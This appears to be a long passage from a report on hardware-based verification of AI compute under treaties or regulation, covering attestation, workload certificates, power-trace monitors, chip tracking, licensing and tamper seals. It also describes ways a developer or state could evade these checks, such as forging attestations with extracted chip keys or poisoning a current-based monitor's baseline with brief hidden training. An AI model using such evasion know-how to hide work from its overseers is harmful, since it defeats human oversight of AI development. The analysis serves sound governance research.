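Any system that sends some private conversations to the authorities could send others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments could use carelessly designed mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Gloria Z considers the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst ways such schemes could fail.

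The danger depends largely on what the classifier can do after it flags something. If it can only block answers, a government that took control of it could censor the chatbot but would not learn who had asked what. If it can also report conversations, the government could use those reports to identify its critics. A regulator could reduce the risk by allowing the classifier to block any dangerous request but report only a few of the most serious kinds, such as detailed plans for a biological attack.

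Attestation offers some protection against secret abuse. A government that wanted to add a new category of reports would have to change the measured software or the classifier's weights, and the change would appear in the log. Targeting one person would also be harder if every user's device accepted only software listed in the log. But the approved classifier could already contain a hidden rule about a particular name or subject, and reviewers might not find it among billions of weights. Attestation also doesn't protect against a government that changes the rules openly and can legally force the developer to comply.

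Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each act of enforcement. The same principle could apply to reading flagged conversations. The software could encrypt each one so that opening it required two of three keys, held by the developer, the regulator and a court. This would stop the developer's staff from browsing conversations out of curiosity, and stop the regulator from obtaining them in bulk without the agreement of the developer or the court. How much this protects users depends on how independent the three keyholders are, and there would be no protection in a country where the government controls all of them.

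## How can an outsider know that nothing else is running?

A safety filter inside a protected environment has no effect on work that runs outside it. Suppose the developer's approved chatbot runs in confidential virtual machines throughout the datacentre, and every one passes attestation. The hypervisor on one server could still start another confidential virtual machine with a different model and no filter. Gloria Z calls this difference between attesting to one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole" in plans to build oversight on private AI services.

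The approved virtual machine cannot provide evidence about another virtual machine on the same host, because the hardware isolates the two from each other as well as from the host. The isolation that protects a customer's data therefore also makes undeclared work harder to find.

### How much one per cent can hide

Completeness means that the declared workloads account for all the computing done. No verifier is likely to establish this perfectly, so it matters how much a prover could do with the computing that goes undetected. Gloria Z imagines a datacentre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, whose owner secretly uses 1% of the capacity. The hidden share performs 10^17 operations a second and would reach the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, after 10^7 seconds. That is about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to about 100.

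This assumes full utilisation. The general formula is:

time = threshold ÷ (number of GPUs × hidden share × peak rate × utilisation)

| Hidden share of 10,000 GPUs | Equivalent GPUs | Time to 10^24 at full utilisation | Time at 34% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years | 9.3 years |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days | 340 days |
| 5% | 500 | 23 days | 68 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days | 34 days |

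To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations over a full year, the verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of this datacentre's capacity. At a site ten times as large, the unaccounted share would have to be ten times smaller. The task is much easier with a looser threshold of 10^26 operations, which the hidden 1% would need almost 32 years to reach.

An owner could take the hidden share from every GPU, using 1% of its time (a little over 14 minutes a day), rather than set aside a fixed group of chips.

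### Chips that log everything they do

One solution is to make every chip record all its work. A measured start records whatever software the operator loads, approved or not. Secure boot is stricter, because the chip runs only system software (the firmware and operating system) with an approved signature. Baker and colleagues would use secure boot to keep the same monitoring software on every chip at all times. System software controls what other programs on a chip can do, so an operator could not start an extra workload without the monitor recording it.

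Chip vendors normally decide which software to approve. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could do this instead if the vendor's signing key were revoked. Secure boot would also have to be permanent, since owners can often turn it off. A firmware update could remove that option, although attackers have found ways round earlier attempts to do this. Alternatively, a hardware counter could advance whenever the chip ran without approved firmware, so an inspector could later tell that it had. The verifier could also demand attestations at random times with a short deadline, or use an electricity meter to check that nobody had restarted the chip.

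In the example, the developer loads a training job and declares in a standard format that it is training, and which parts of memory hold the weights and the data. The monitor checks this against what the program does. The chip then signs a workload certificate, a statement about the code, model and data that produced a result. In simplified form:

certificate = Sign(H(code) ‖ H(data) ‖ H(starting model) ‖ H(finished model) ‖ GPU-hours)

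Limited open-source software for such certificates has existed since 2023. But a genuine certificate for each declared job does not establish completeness, because the developer could delete the certificate of a job it wanted to hide. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to prevent this:

- Each chip keeps a permanent count of the certificates it has signed. If the count is 412 and the developer hands over 411, one is missing.
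- The chips stay switched on and hold their certificates in memory. The verifier supplies a password at start-up, and a chip that can still produce it has not restarted and lost its records.
- The verifier adds up the GPU-hours in the certificates. The developer's 7,200 GPUs provide 5,184,000 GPU-hours in 30 days. If the certificates cover only 5,100,000, the missing hours could have held up to 3 × 10^23 operations.
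- The chips send out their certificates regularly and slow down unless they receive a confirmation.

A prover might also mix a few chips without the monitor into a cluster and give them the secret part of a job. To prevent this, each monitored chip could block data exchange with any chip that lacks a certificate from the verifier.

### Models disguised as something else

Nothing in the hardware distinguishes a model's weights from other numbers. A developer could declare a weather simulation and store the weights as a grid of temperatures, or declare that a cluster was answering users and encode a newly trained model in the answers. The certificate would be genuine in both cases, but would show only that a certain program had turned certain numbers into others. The monitor therefore has to examine what happens inside the cluster as well as what enters and leaves.

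Some features of training are hard to hide. The chips repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights, so the pattern of data movement can show where the weights are. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring training code to follow a fixed structure:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights after step i. Each g is a gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on one batch of data, and u is the rule that turns gradients into an update. A cheat might write a "training" program that copies a finished model out of the supposed data. This structure would let the program change the weights only through gradients, which the verifier could recalculate with its own program. Limiting u to a short text, for example under 10,000 characters, would leave no room to hide a model in it.

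Data can be disguised as well. To detect this, a verifier could check whether words or symbols appear about as often as is normal for that kind of data, or measure how well a known model predicts the data. Baker and colleagues list checking workloads that may be disguised as an unsolved research problem. A template would also cause trouble for honest researchers whose new training methods did not fit it, and scientific computing on the same GPUs would need separate rules. The operator could move such work to ordinary processors, or show it to the verifier if it was not sensitive.

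The verifier receives hashes, GPU-hours and the short results of checks, so it does not have to see the customer's secrets. But the monitor needs access to every job's code, weights and data. In a confidential datacentre it would have to run inside the protected boundary, where a flaw in it could expose every customer. Baker and colleagues would therefore keep it small. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines.

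### Matching electricity to declared work

A verifier that does not want to rely on the chips' own records can measure the chips from outside. Baker and colleagues propose sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The aim is to show that the declared work used nearly all of the chips' capacity, not just to estimate how much computing a customer did, which a cloud company can do from the customer's bill.

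The simplest method requires only a meter that shows when each server is active. The verifier counts the chip-hours and calculates how many the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

In the example, the 7,200 GPUs ran for 90 days, or 15.6 million chip-hours, and the developer declares a training run of 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the developer really achieved a utilisation of 34%, but the verifier believes that 40% was possible. At 40%, the declared run would have needed only 85% of the chip-hours. The other 2.3 million could have been used for 3.4 × 10^24 operations, more than three times the strict threshold. The verifier cannot tell whether the developer's software was inefficient or the developer trained a second model.

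If the verifier assumed a lower achievable utilisation, it would clear the honest developer, but a dishonest one with better software could use the spare capacity for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help provers make their software more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since the provers would save on electricity.

Power readings could instead give a direct estimate of the operations performed:

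operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

The number of operations per joule varies with the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and the amount of data moving to and from memory. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which is as large as the hidden share in Gloria Z's example. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this can be quicker than storing the results. A prover could claim that hidden work was this kind of repetition, unless the rules limited how much repetition was allowed. Ordinary inference doesn't repeat calculations in this way, so the estimate is easier.

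The same readings may also fit several explanations. Suppose one server's readings fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but it actually ran 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It therefore completed 400 units and hid 200 of them. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would accept only declarations in which each server did the job it does more efficiently.

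The verifier can learn from power totals how much computing the customer did and how efficient its software is, both of which rivals would like to know, but not what the model contains. Putting a sensor on every chip improves accuracy, though it could mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

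### Recognising work by its current

A finer measurement can show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned only the patterns of permitted activity (answering prompts and sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. Kimpson then ran prohibited training and disguised it in five ways, such as switching rapidly between training and answering prompts, or varying the timing of each training step.

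The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically after 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Other researchers had trained programs on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified training with 97% accuracy from the current a GPU draws, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% using the GPU's internal readings. Both studies also tested disguises, a gap Ansari had noted in a survey. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% against one disguise that their program had not learned. A program that learns only permitted work doesn't need to anticipate every disguise, because hidden training can evade it only by looking like the declared work.

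The monitor's weakness is its recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out something innocent, the monitor raises obvious false alarms. When Kimpson omitted idling, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. If the recording includes forbidden training, the error is harder to notice. The monitor sets its alarm level so that 5% of a sample of permitted work would exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to a sample of 340, the level rose so far that the monitor missed one of the disguised runs completely. An operator could therefore hide such a run by secretly training for 90 seconds while the verifier made the recording. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem, because the monitor still detected undisguised training.

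Kimpson used one GPU and a small model, and did not test an operator that adjusted its disguise after studying the monitor. False alarms would also be a serious problem at scale, since one every 8.8 hours on a single GPU would mean about 820 an hour across the developer's 7,200 GPUs. The verifier could investigate only machines that raised alarms repeatedly, but an owner could exploit this by moving its hidden work from machine to machine.

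Precise readings are also riskier for the customer. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 samples a second, and Ansari notes that attackers can use power and timing measurements to extract secrets from TEEs. Encryption does not prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, explains that the hypervisor can still observe the timing of a customer's operations, and that AMD does not promise to protect against such leaks. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the sensors' logs on site, under the owner's supervision, so that detailed recordings never leave the building.

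### Why detailed counters expose secrets

The GPU's performance counters could settle many of these doubts, but they are also the clearest example of a measurement that reveals too much to the verifier. Gloria Z cites attacks called CounterSEVeillance, which can recover secrets from counters because some programs perform different operations for different data. For example, if a program processes an encryption key bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1, someone who reads the multiplication counter after every step can work out the whole key.

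Coarser readings would greatly reduce the danger. A GPU that performs 10^15 operations a second can do at most 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so the verifier could work out from a single daily total how busy it had been without learning the order of the steps. The customer would still disclose how heavily people used its service, though a total for the whole datacentre would make this harder to infer. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns the counters off, so the company would have to add a way to release totals without allowing detailed readings.

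The counters would also need protection from the operator. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress them. Ansari thinks the existing counters suit cooperative cloud companies but are the weakest form of on-chip metering against a hostile one, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

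### Is the declared model filling the memory?

A verifier can also check an operator's claim about what a GPU's memory holds by giving the GPU a task that it can finish in time only if the claim is true. Monfared and colleagues developed a version of this test that does not depend on a trusted chip or host. The verifier fills the GPU's memory with random data and asks for a hash of that data. The GPU can read its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from elsewhere, so a late answer suggests that some of the data had been moved out to make room for other work.

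A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a read speed of 2,000 gigabytes a second can read all of its memory in 0.04 seconds. If the operator had moved 20 gigabytes to another machine over a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second, fetching them back would add 0.2 seconds. A deadline of 0.1 seconds would expose this. The operator cannot save space by compressing the data, because random data do not compress.

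Random data push out the customer's model, so this test interrupts its service. Gloria Z suggests asking for a quick calculation on the declared model's weights instead, which can stay where they are. The regulator would need to know the right answer without having the weights. When the model went through its safety tests in a TEE, the same program could also have prepared a list of random numbers and correct answers, and sent it to the regulator in encrypted form:

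answer = H(random number ‖ weights)

The regulator would use each random number once and learn only whether the weights were in place, and perhaps how busy the GPU was. Suppose the owner swaps in another model for 14 minutes a day, or 1% of the time. One challenge at a random moment has a 1% chance of catching the swap, while 300 a day have a 95% chance. At 0.04 seconds each, 300 challenges would take 12 seconds of GPU time a day.

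An operator could pass the test and still run undeclared work. If the approved model occupies 70 of the 80 gigabytes, a smaller model can run in the rest. The cores could also use the approved weights for undeclared work, such as producing training data for another model. A spare GPU of the same type in the next rack might respond in place of a busy one, so the verifier should challenge all the declared GPUs at the same time.

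Monfared and colleagues also designed puzzles that measure how much computing capacity is free, for example by having the GPU multiply two large tables of random numbers. A busy chip takes longer, but the delay doesn't show whether its other work is declared or hidden. They describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. That description seems right for challenges in general, which are best combined with power readings and certificates. An operator would then have to keep its false account consistent across all three, as Gloria Z points out.

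### Limiting what hidden work can achieve

Physical limits can reduce the damage from undeclared work without measuring the customer's activity. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links but only enough external capacity for prompts and answers. It could serve users normally but could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model.

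The restriction neither requires access to the customer's code nor reveals anything about the software. It does little to enforce a strict threshold, because 128 GPUs at full utilisation reach 10^24 operations by themselves in about 90 days. Training methods that need little communication weaken it further. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines across continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

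### Chips in undeclared buildings

Even a perfect account of the known datacentres gives no information about chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Many small sites can train a model together, so there may be no large building to find, but the supply chain for the chips is narrow. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with the required level of detail in 2023.

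Baker and colleagues propose a chain of custody, a register of each chip's owner and location from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them, enough to reach 10^24 operations in 12 days. An inspection of 3,000 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The owner might claim that a missing chip had broken, so inspectors would also have to witness the destruction of old ones. Chips sold before the register began are harder to cover, and NVIDIA shipped nearly four million datacentre GPUs in 2023 alone, by one estimate.

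Cameras could watch the chips between visits, or the chips could report their location. To locate a chip, a server sends it a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. An owner who extracted the chip's signing key could send the reply from somewhere else.

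This shows how many chips a customer has and roughly where they are, but not what the customer does with them. Governments may regard this information as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

### Chips that need a licence

A missing chip would matter less if it soon stopped working. Under a proposal called offline licensing, a chip would need a signed licence to run, and the licence would expire after a set time or amount of use. Baker and colleagues would combine licensing with workload certificates, so that the verifier renews a licence only after the chip's certificates have accounted for its work. An undeclared datacentre could not obtain new licences without revealing itself.

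To enforce a strict threshold on computation, designers would have to make unlicensed chips stop altogether and limit each licence to a fixed number of operations. One design that Ansari describes cuts an unlicensed chip's performance to 1%, but 10,000 unlicensed GPUs could still do the work of 100 licensed ones and reach 10^24 operations in 116 days. A thousand stolen GPUs with a month left on their licences would have more than twice the time they need to reach the same total.

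Ansari discusses a circuit by Petrie that could do this. Thousands of small blocks spread across the chip would each count down an allowance and disable an essential part of the chip when the allowance ran out. 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would amount to 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

Licensing need not reveal more about a customer than the certificates do, but it gives whoever issues the licences power over the customer's business. A foreign government with that power could shut down hospitals and banks as well as a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the prover's own chips issue the licences and the verifier only watches the messages those chips send. The verifier would then know about every licensed chip but could not switch any of them off.

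Chips already in use would keep running without a licence, so inspectors would have to track them until they wore out or became obsolete. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

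## Why trust a chip that the audited party owns?

Attestations, workload certificates and licences all depend on secret keys inside chips, and those chips may be in a building the prover owns. Anyone who copies a chip's signing key can put a valid signature on a false report. Hardware makers deal with this risk by assuming that someone trustworthy guards the machine.

*AMD SEV-SNP* lists what a customer has to trust when it uses AMD's confidential virtual machines: AMD, the encryption methods, the processor's firmware and the customer's own software. The customer also has to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware. In most clouds, the company that houses the machine also runs the hypervisor, so the customer relies on that company to keep the hardware physically secure even though it doesn't trust the company to administer the machine.

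Trusting a chip that the audited party owns makes sense in business. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) argues that a cloud company that tampered with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. But a state that is training a powerful model after promising not to may have much more to gain. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that attempts to evade a treaty would come from well-resourced governments.

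| | Commercial confidential computing | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | the operator's software and administrators | the owner of the machines, perhaps backed by its government |
| Physical access to running machines | only people whom the customer trusts to guard them | the suspect |
| Time and money | no more than the customer's data are worth | years, and a state's budget |
| Chip maker | both sides trust it | one side may have influence over it |
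| Main fear | theft of the customer's secrets | false reports about the owner's own work |

Many real cases fall between these two columns. O'Gara and colleagues place attackers on a scale according to how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. The cloud company in the example would spend little and has a lot to lose if caught. An AI company hiding a training run from its regulator would spend more but still try not to be caught. A government about to abandon a treaty might spend heavily and not care who found out. Hardware that is secure enough against the cloud company may be useless against the government.

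### Which guarantees survive

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the current TEEs of Intel and AMD using equipment costing less than $1,000. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for certifying secret software, points out that someone who can do this can forge attestation reports.

Neither vendor treats this as a fault in its product. AMD's security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had already written that earlier attacks went beyond what its memory encryption was meant to protect, and Intel (2025) announced that the new research did not change its position. *AMD SEV-SNP* also finds that the attacks support the decision to leave physical access out of the threat model. That is fair to the vendors, who never promised to stop physical attacks, but it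 means they don't offer the protection a treaty verifier needs most.

AMD sometimes does more than it promises. In December 2025 it released updates for another flaw that takes physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an additional layer of defence. The attacks on memory encryption are harder to stop. According to Sakurai, a real fix requires new hardware, and waiting for it is unrealistic as of 2026.

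Confidential computing was once closer to what a verifier needs. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, Intel designed SGX for home computers, to protect films and other licensed content from the machine's owner. The design treated the owner as the attacker, though the stakes were low. Sakurai notes that the consumer version of SGX resisted the kind of attack that now works on servers, and that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons.

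Suppose the developer in the example buys the 900 servers it has been renting, copies the signing keys from nine of them, and uses those nine to train a second model. When the auditor sends a nonce, the developer can sign a report that contains the nonce and the approved measurement, whatever the server is running. Random timing and short deadlines do not help, because the developer can produce the report immediately. It can forge workload certificates in the same way if it has the keys that sign them. The regulator's secret test questions are also at risk if a test runs on one of these machines.

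Other guarantees don't depend on the chip. The hash function still prevents the developer from finding a different model that matches the commitment from the safety tests, and the developer cannot quietly remove an entry from a public log. The hardware still protects the weights against outside hackers who break into the operator's software, and against employees who can't enter the server room.

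The auditor can also partly limit the number of forgeries. Sakurai explains that the vendor's certificate ties each signing key to the identifier of one chip, so a stolen key cannot produce reports for other machines. The developer therefore has to attack every server on which it wants to hide work. This is a small obstacle because nine servers hold 72 GPUs, which at full utilisation would reach the strict threshold of 10^24 operations in about 161 days.

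### The record of flaws

An owner may not have to open a server if the chip or its firmware contains a flaw that software can exploit. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities, about one a week, discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust.

The number is hard to interpret. Intel made the count itself, and the total does not show how serious the flaws were or how many an attacker could have exploited. A company that searches harder will also find more flaws, and the count does not cover NVIDIA's GPUs. But a verifier needs the chips to withstand a patient attacker for years, and one flaw that the attacker keeps secret may be enough to defeat them. Given the rate of discovery in 2024, it would be rash to assume that no flaws remain.

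Another concern is how well chip companies search for flaws in their products. Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered that year. Academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products. NVIDIA had no reward programme for reporting flaws at the time. Companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000 for even the worst hardware flaw, and a government that wanted to keep a flaw secret could easily pay more.

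Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips:

| Obstacle | What it means for a verifier |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | lone researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies |
| Weak security practices | outside experts do little testing, and leading AI chips lack a separate module used only for security |
| Performance against security | better protection can slow a chip down or delay its release |
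| Untrusted supply chain | the verifier may distrust the designer or the factory |
| Untrusted surroundings | the prover may control the building and the network |
| Lack of adaptability | a flaw in the circuits usually lasts as long as the chip |

They regard the track record and the security practices as past or present failings, and the other obstacles as inherent in the technology. The track record has improved in places. In the early 2010s people often broke the secure boot of iPhones, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had not been updated for several years. But an attacker working for a state might have methods that are not public.

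The most expensive obstacle may be that flawed chips are hard to repair. Replacing four million GPUs, roughly the number NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, checks that rely on the AI chips will probably have design flaws that a prover can exploit and nobody can repair. They allow that existing features may still turn out to be secure enough.

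### The company behind the keys

The chip's vendor has even more power over the evidence than the chip's owner does. Every attestation report depends on a chain of certificates that ends with the vendor, and Sakurai notes that the vendor knows either the chip's signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. Someone at the vendor with access to either could sign a report about software that never ran. Inspecting the datacentre would not reveal the forgery, because nobody would have tampered with the machine.

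Vendors also sign firmware updates. A dishonest vendor could sign firmware that records false measurements, and every chip that installed it would accept it as genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide its own presence, because firmware takes part in measuring itself.

A company has strong commercial reasons not to do any of this, but a government might be able to order it to, or place an agent among its staff. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply chain for AI chips, with NVIDIA designing most of the chips and Taiwan's TSMC making them.

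If China wanted to check American datacentres under a treaty, it would have to rely on certificates from American companies. If the United States checked Chinese datacentres that used NVIDIA chips, it might be content with the certificates, but China would worry about hidden functions that could steal its models or disable its machines. With chips from Huawei, which also has a design for confidential computing, the two countries' positions would be reversed. Buying from a trusted factory doesn't solve the problem, because each side would trust different factories. China has no reason, for example, to trust the factories from which the American defence department obtains chips under its trusted-supplier programme.

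### Guarded buildings

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) describes two general responses. One is to keep the chips as they are and add evidence that they are in a trustworthy datacentre. The other, which it calls more demanding, is to design against attackers who have physical access or can tamper with the chip maker's supply chain.

*Attestable Audit* recommends the simpler course of having a neutral third party host the machine that runs the audit. A developer that hosted its own audit could forge the certificate, and a dishonest host could steal the developer's code. Cloud companies are natural candidates because they tightly control access to their buildings and often keep the locations secret.

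This works quite well in the original example, where the developer rents its machines from a company with no stake in its success. If the developer ran its own datacentre, a neutral host could still run the safety test, but it could not show what the developer's datacentre was doing. Two rival states would first have to find a host that both trusted with the weights of their best models. Secret locations protect a commercial host, but they would be a drawback under a treaty because the verifier needs to know where the chips are.

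If the audited party owns the building, the verifier has to help guard it. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident security cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, which inspectors would check on site. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections could begin at once and can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Shared guarding helps against a dishonest owner, but only if the owner lets the inspectors in. Technicians also open servers often for ordinary repairs, so anyone watching the cameras would have to distinguish the replacement of a memory module from an attack.

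### Sealed enclosures

A seal around each server would make that easier. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply tell that someone has attacked it, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to succeed. In between are tamper-resistant devices, which stop only attackers with smaller budgets.

Engineers have spent decades building strong enclosures for small devices. *Unmitigated Risk* describes IBM's 4758, a security module from the late 1990s that erased its keys if anyone opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. An enclosure for an AI server could contain a fine mesh that senses an intrusion, or fill the space inside with radio waves and detect changes in how they reflect. If breached, it would delete keys or permanently disable the chips.

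AI servers are harder to seal than small modules. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while a single AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Electronic sensors also stop working without electricity, so an enclosure might need a battery even during shipping. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure that needs no battery. It derives its key from tiny variations in its own material, so anyone who damages the material destroys the key.

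If each of the developer's 900 enclosures wrongly detected an attack once in ten years, it would happen 90 times a year, or about once every four days. Each false alarm might shut down a server in the middle of a training run. Seals also keep the owner's technicians away from broken parts, so an inspector might have to be present for every repair.

A sealed enclosure protects the machine from whoever has it, so unlike a neutral host, it is useful when the owner is the suspect. But it is doubtful that anyone can make one tamper-proof against a state, which could buy many copies and practise on them. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. That is one person's impression, but the expert's field has worked on the problem for a long time.

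Making tampering evident with seals is a more modest aim, and it may be enough for verification, whose purpose is to detect cheating. If the developer had broken the seals on 100 of its 900 servers, inspectors who examined 25 servers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal. If it had broken only nine, as in the earlier example, they would need to examine about 250 for the same chance. Such seals are less useful for licensing schemes meant to stop forbidden work, because an owner who no longer minded discovery could break them all and keep using the chips.

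### Open designs and inspected chips

A seal cannot correct a flaw or hidden function that the chip had when it left the factory. Publishing the design is one way to find these. Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, do this for the root of trust, the small component that holds a chip's keys and measures the first firmware to load. Both sides of a treaty could study and test such a design. One expert told Baker and colleagues of a laboratory that does about 90% of its security testing on open hardware, because it is easier to study and its developers respond more readily.

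Publication would reveal some of the vendors' trade secrets, although Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken many of the secrets of leading AI chips. A published design also doesn't prove what is in a finished chip. A manufacturer could include the open component as a decoy and use other circuits instead, so the verifier has to check that the rest of the chip depends on the open component.

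Inspectors could take apart a random sample of the chips. Laboratories already remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each under an electron microscope, usually to investigate faults or settle patent disputes. The inspectors would compare the images with the claimed design, then examine the design for hidden functions. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across, so the work takes a long time. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security component, or stripping many copies of the chip to different layers so that several microscopes can work at once.

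The inspection destroys the chips, but the sample can be small. If a manufacturer had altered 1% of its chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. At $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million, not counting the laboratory work. Inspectors would still have to find the alteration within the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that malicious circuits become harder to find as chips become more complex. But a secret alteration would be hard to organise. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people in a company would normally know of any change to an existing chip, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

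These methods work well against a dishonest manufacturer or an owner who has replaced genuine chips with altered ones, if the inspectors choose the sample. They offer little protection if the owner has copied a key from a genuine chip. The 2025 attacks worked on chips that the vendors had built as intended, so even a perfect inspection would have confirmed only that the chips matched their design.

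### Certificates from more than one party

A treaty could also reduce the vendor's power by requiring more than one certificate. For example, each chip could hold two signing keys, one certified by the vendor and the other by the verifier's inspectors. A report would count only if it was signed with both keys, so neither the vendor nor the inspectors could forge one alone.

The chip would have to generate the inspectors' key internally and let both sides check that nobody had learned it. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the problems that arise when the verifier does not trust the designer. The vendor and the verifier would also need to share the power to approve firmware. A vendor that kept this power to itself could replace the software that used both keys. If the verifier alone had it, a foreign government could block an urgent security update.

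Two certificates protect against a dishonest vendor much better than against a dishonest owner. Both keys would be in the same chip, and an owner who could extract one could probably extract the other.

### Proof of who holds the machine

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, takes the simpler approach of adding a certificate from the organisation that manages the machine, as evidence of the machine's surroundings. This is meant to stop an attacker from breaking into a machine at home and passing it off as one in a guarded datacentre. It works even if the attacker has stolen that machine's signing key, because the organisation never issued a certificate for the chip the key belongs to.

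The scheme adds only the organisation itself to the parties that must be trusted. An organisation that discovers an attack can withdraw its certificate immediately, while a chip vendor may take some time to act on a report. The prototype covers technologies from Intel, AMD and Arm, although Sakurai tested Arm's version in emulation because no production hardware was available.

Certificates from the cloud company would help the regulator in the original example. A dishonest developer might claim that its model runs in the cloud company's datacentre, while the reports come from a tampered machine in the developer's own office. The regulator could use the certificates to reject those reports. In this case, the suspect is the cloud company's customer, and the cloud company holds the datacentre's machines.

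TEE Anchor provides no protection if the organisation that signs the certificates is the suspect. The developer that bought its 900 servers could issue valid certificates for all of them, including the nine it had tampered with. Sakurai makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security and for where it buys its hardware.

Inspectors could use the same software to sign a certificate for each server after sealing it, and withdraw the certificate as soon as they found a broken seal. The auditor would reject any later report from that server, even one with a genuine signature. Between visits, an owner who had defeated a seal could still pass off false reports as true, so the inspectors would have to return often enough to catch a hidden training run before it finished.

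## Can a datacentre be verified without trusting its chips?

Seals, inspections and extra certificates can make reports from the prover's chips more believable. A verifier could instead ignore those reports and check the work from outside. Data enters and leaves a datacentre through a limited number of cables. If a device on those cables records the traffic in a form the prover cannot change, the verifier can later pick some of the work, have other machines repeat it, and compare the results with the record.

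MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes the second half of this idea. A technical body would check declarations of workloads by having the workloads run again. If the available methods gave too little assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and keep them off under inspection.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a "Secure Gateway Device" as the recording device. It is a kind of network tap, which copies or hashes the data passing along a cable. The device has not been built yet, but they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

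### Hashing the traffic

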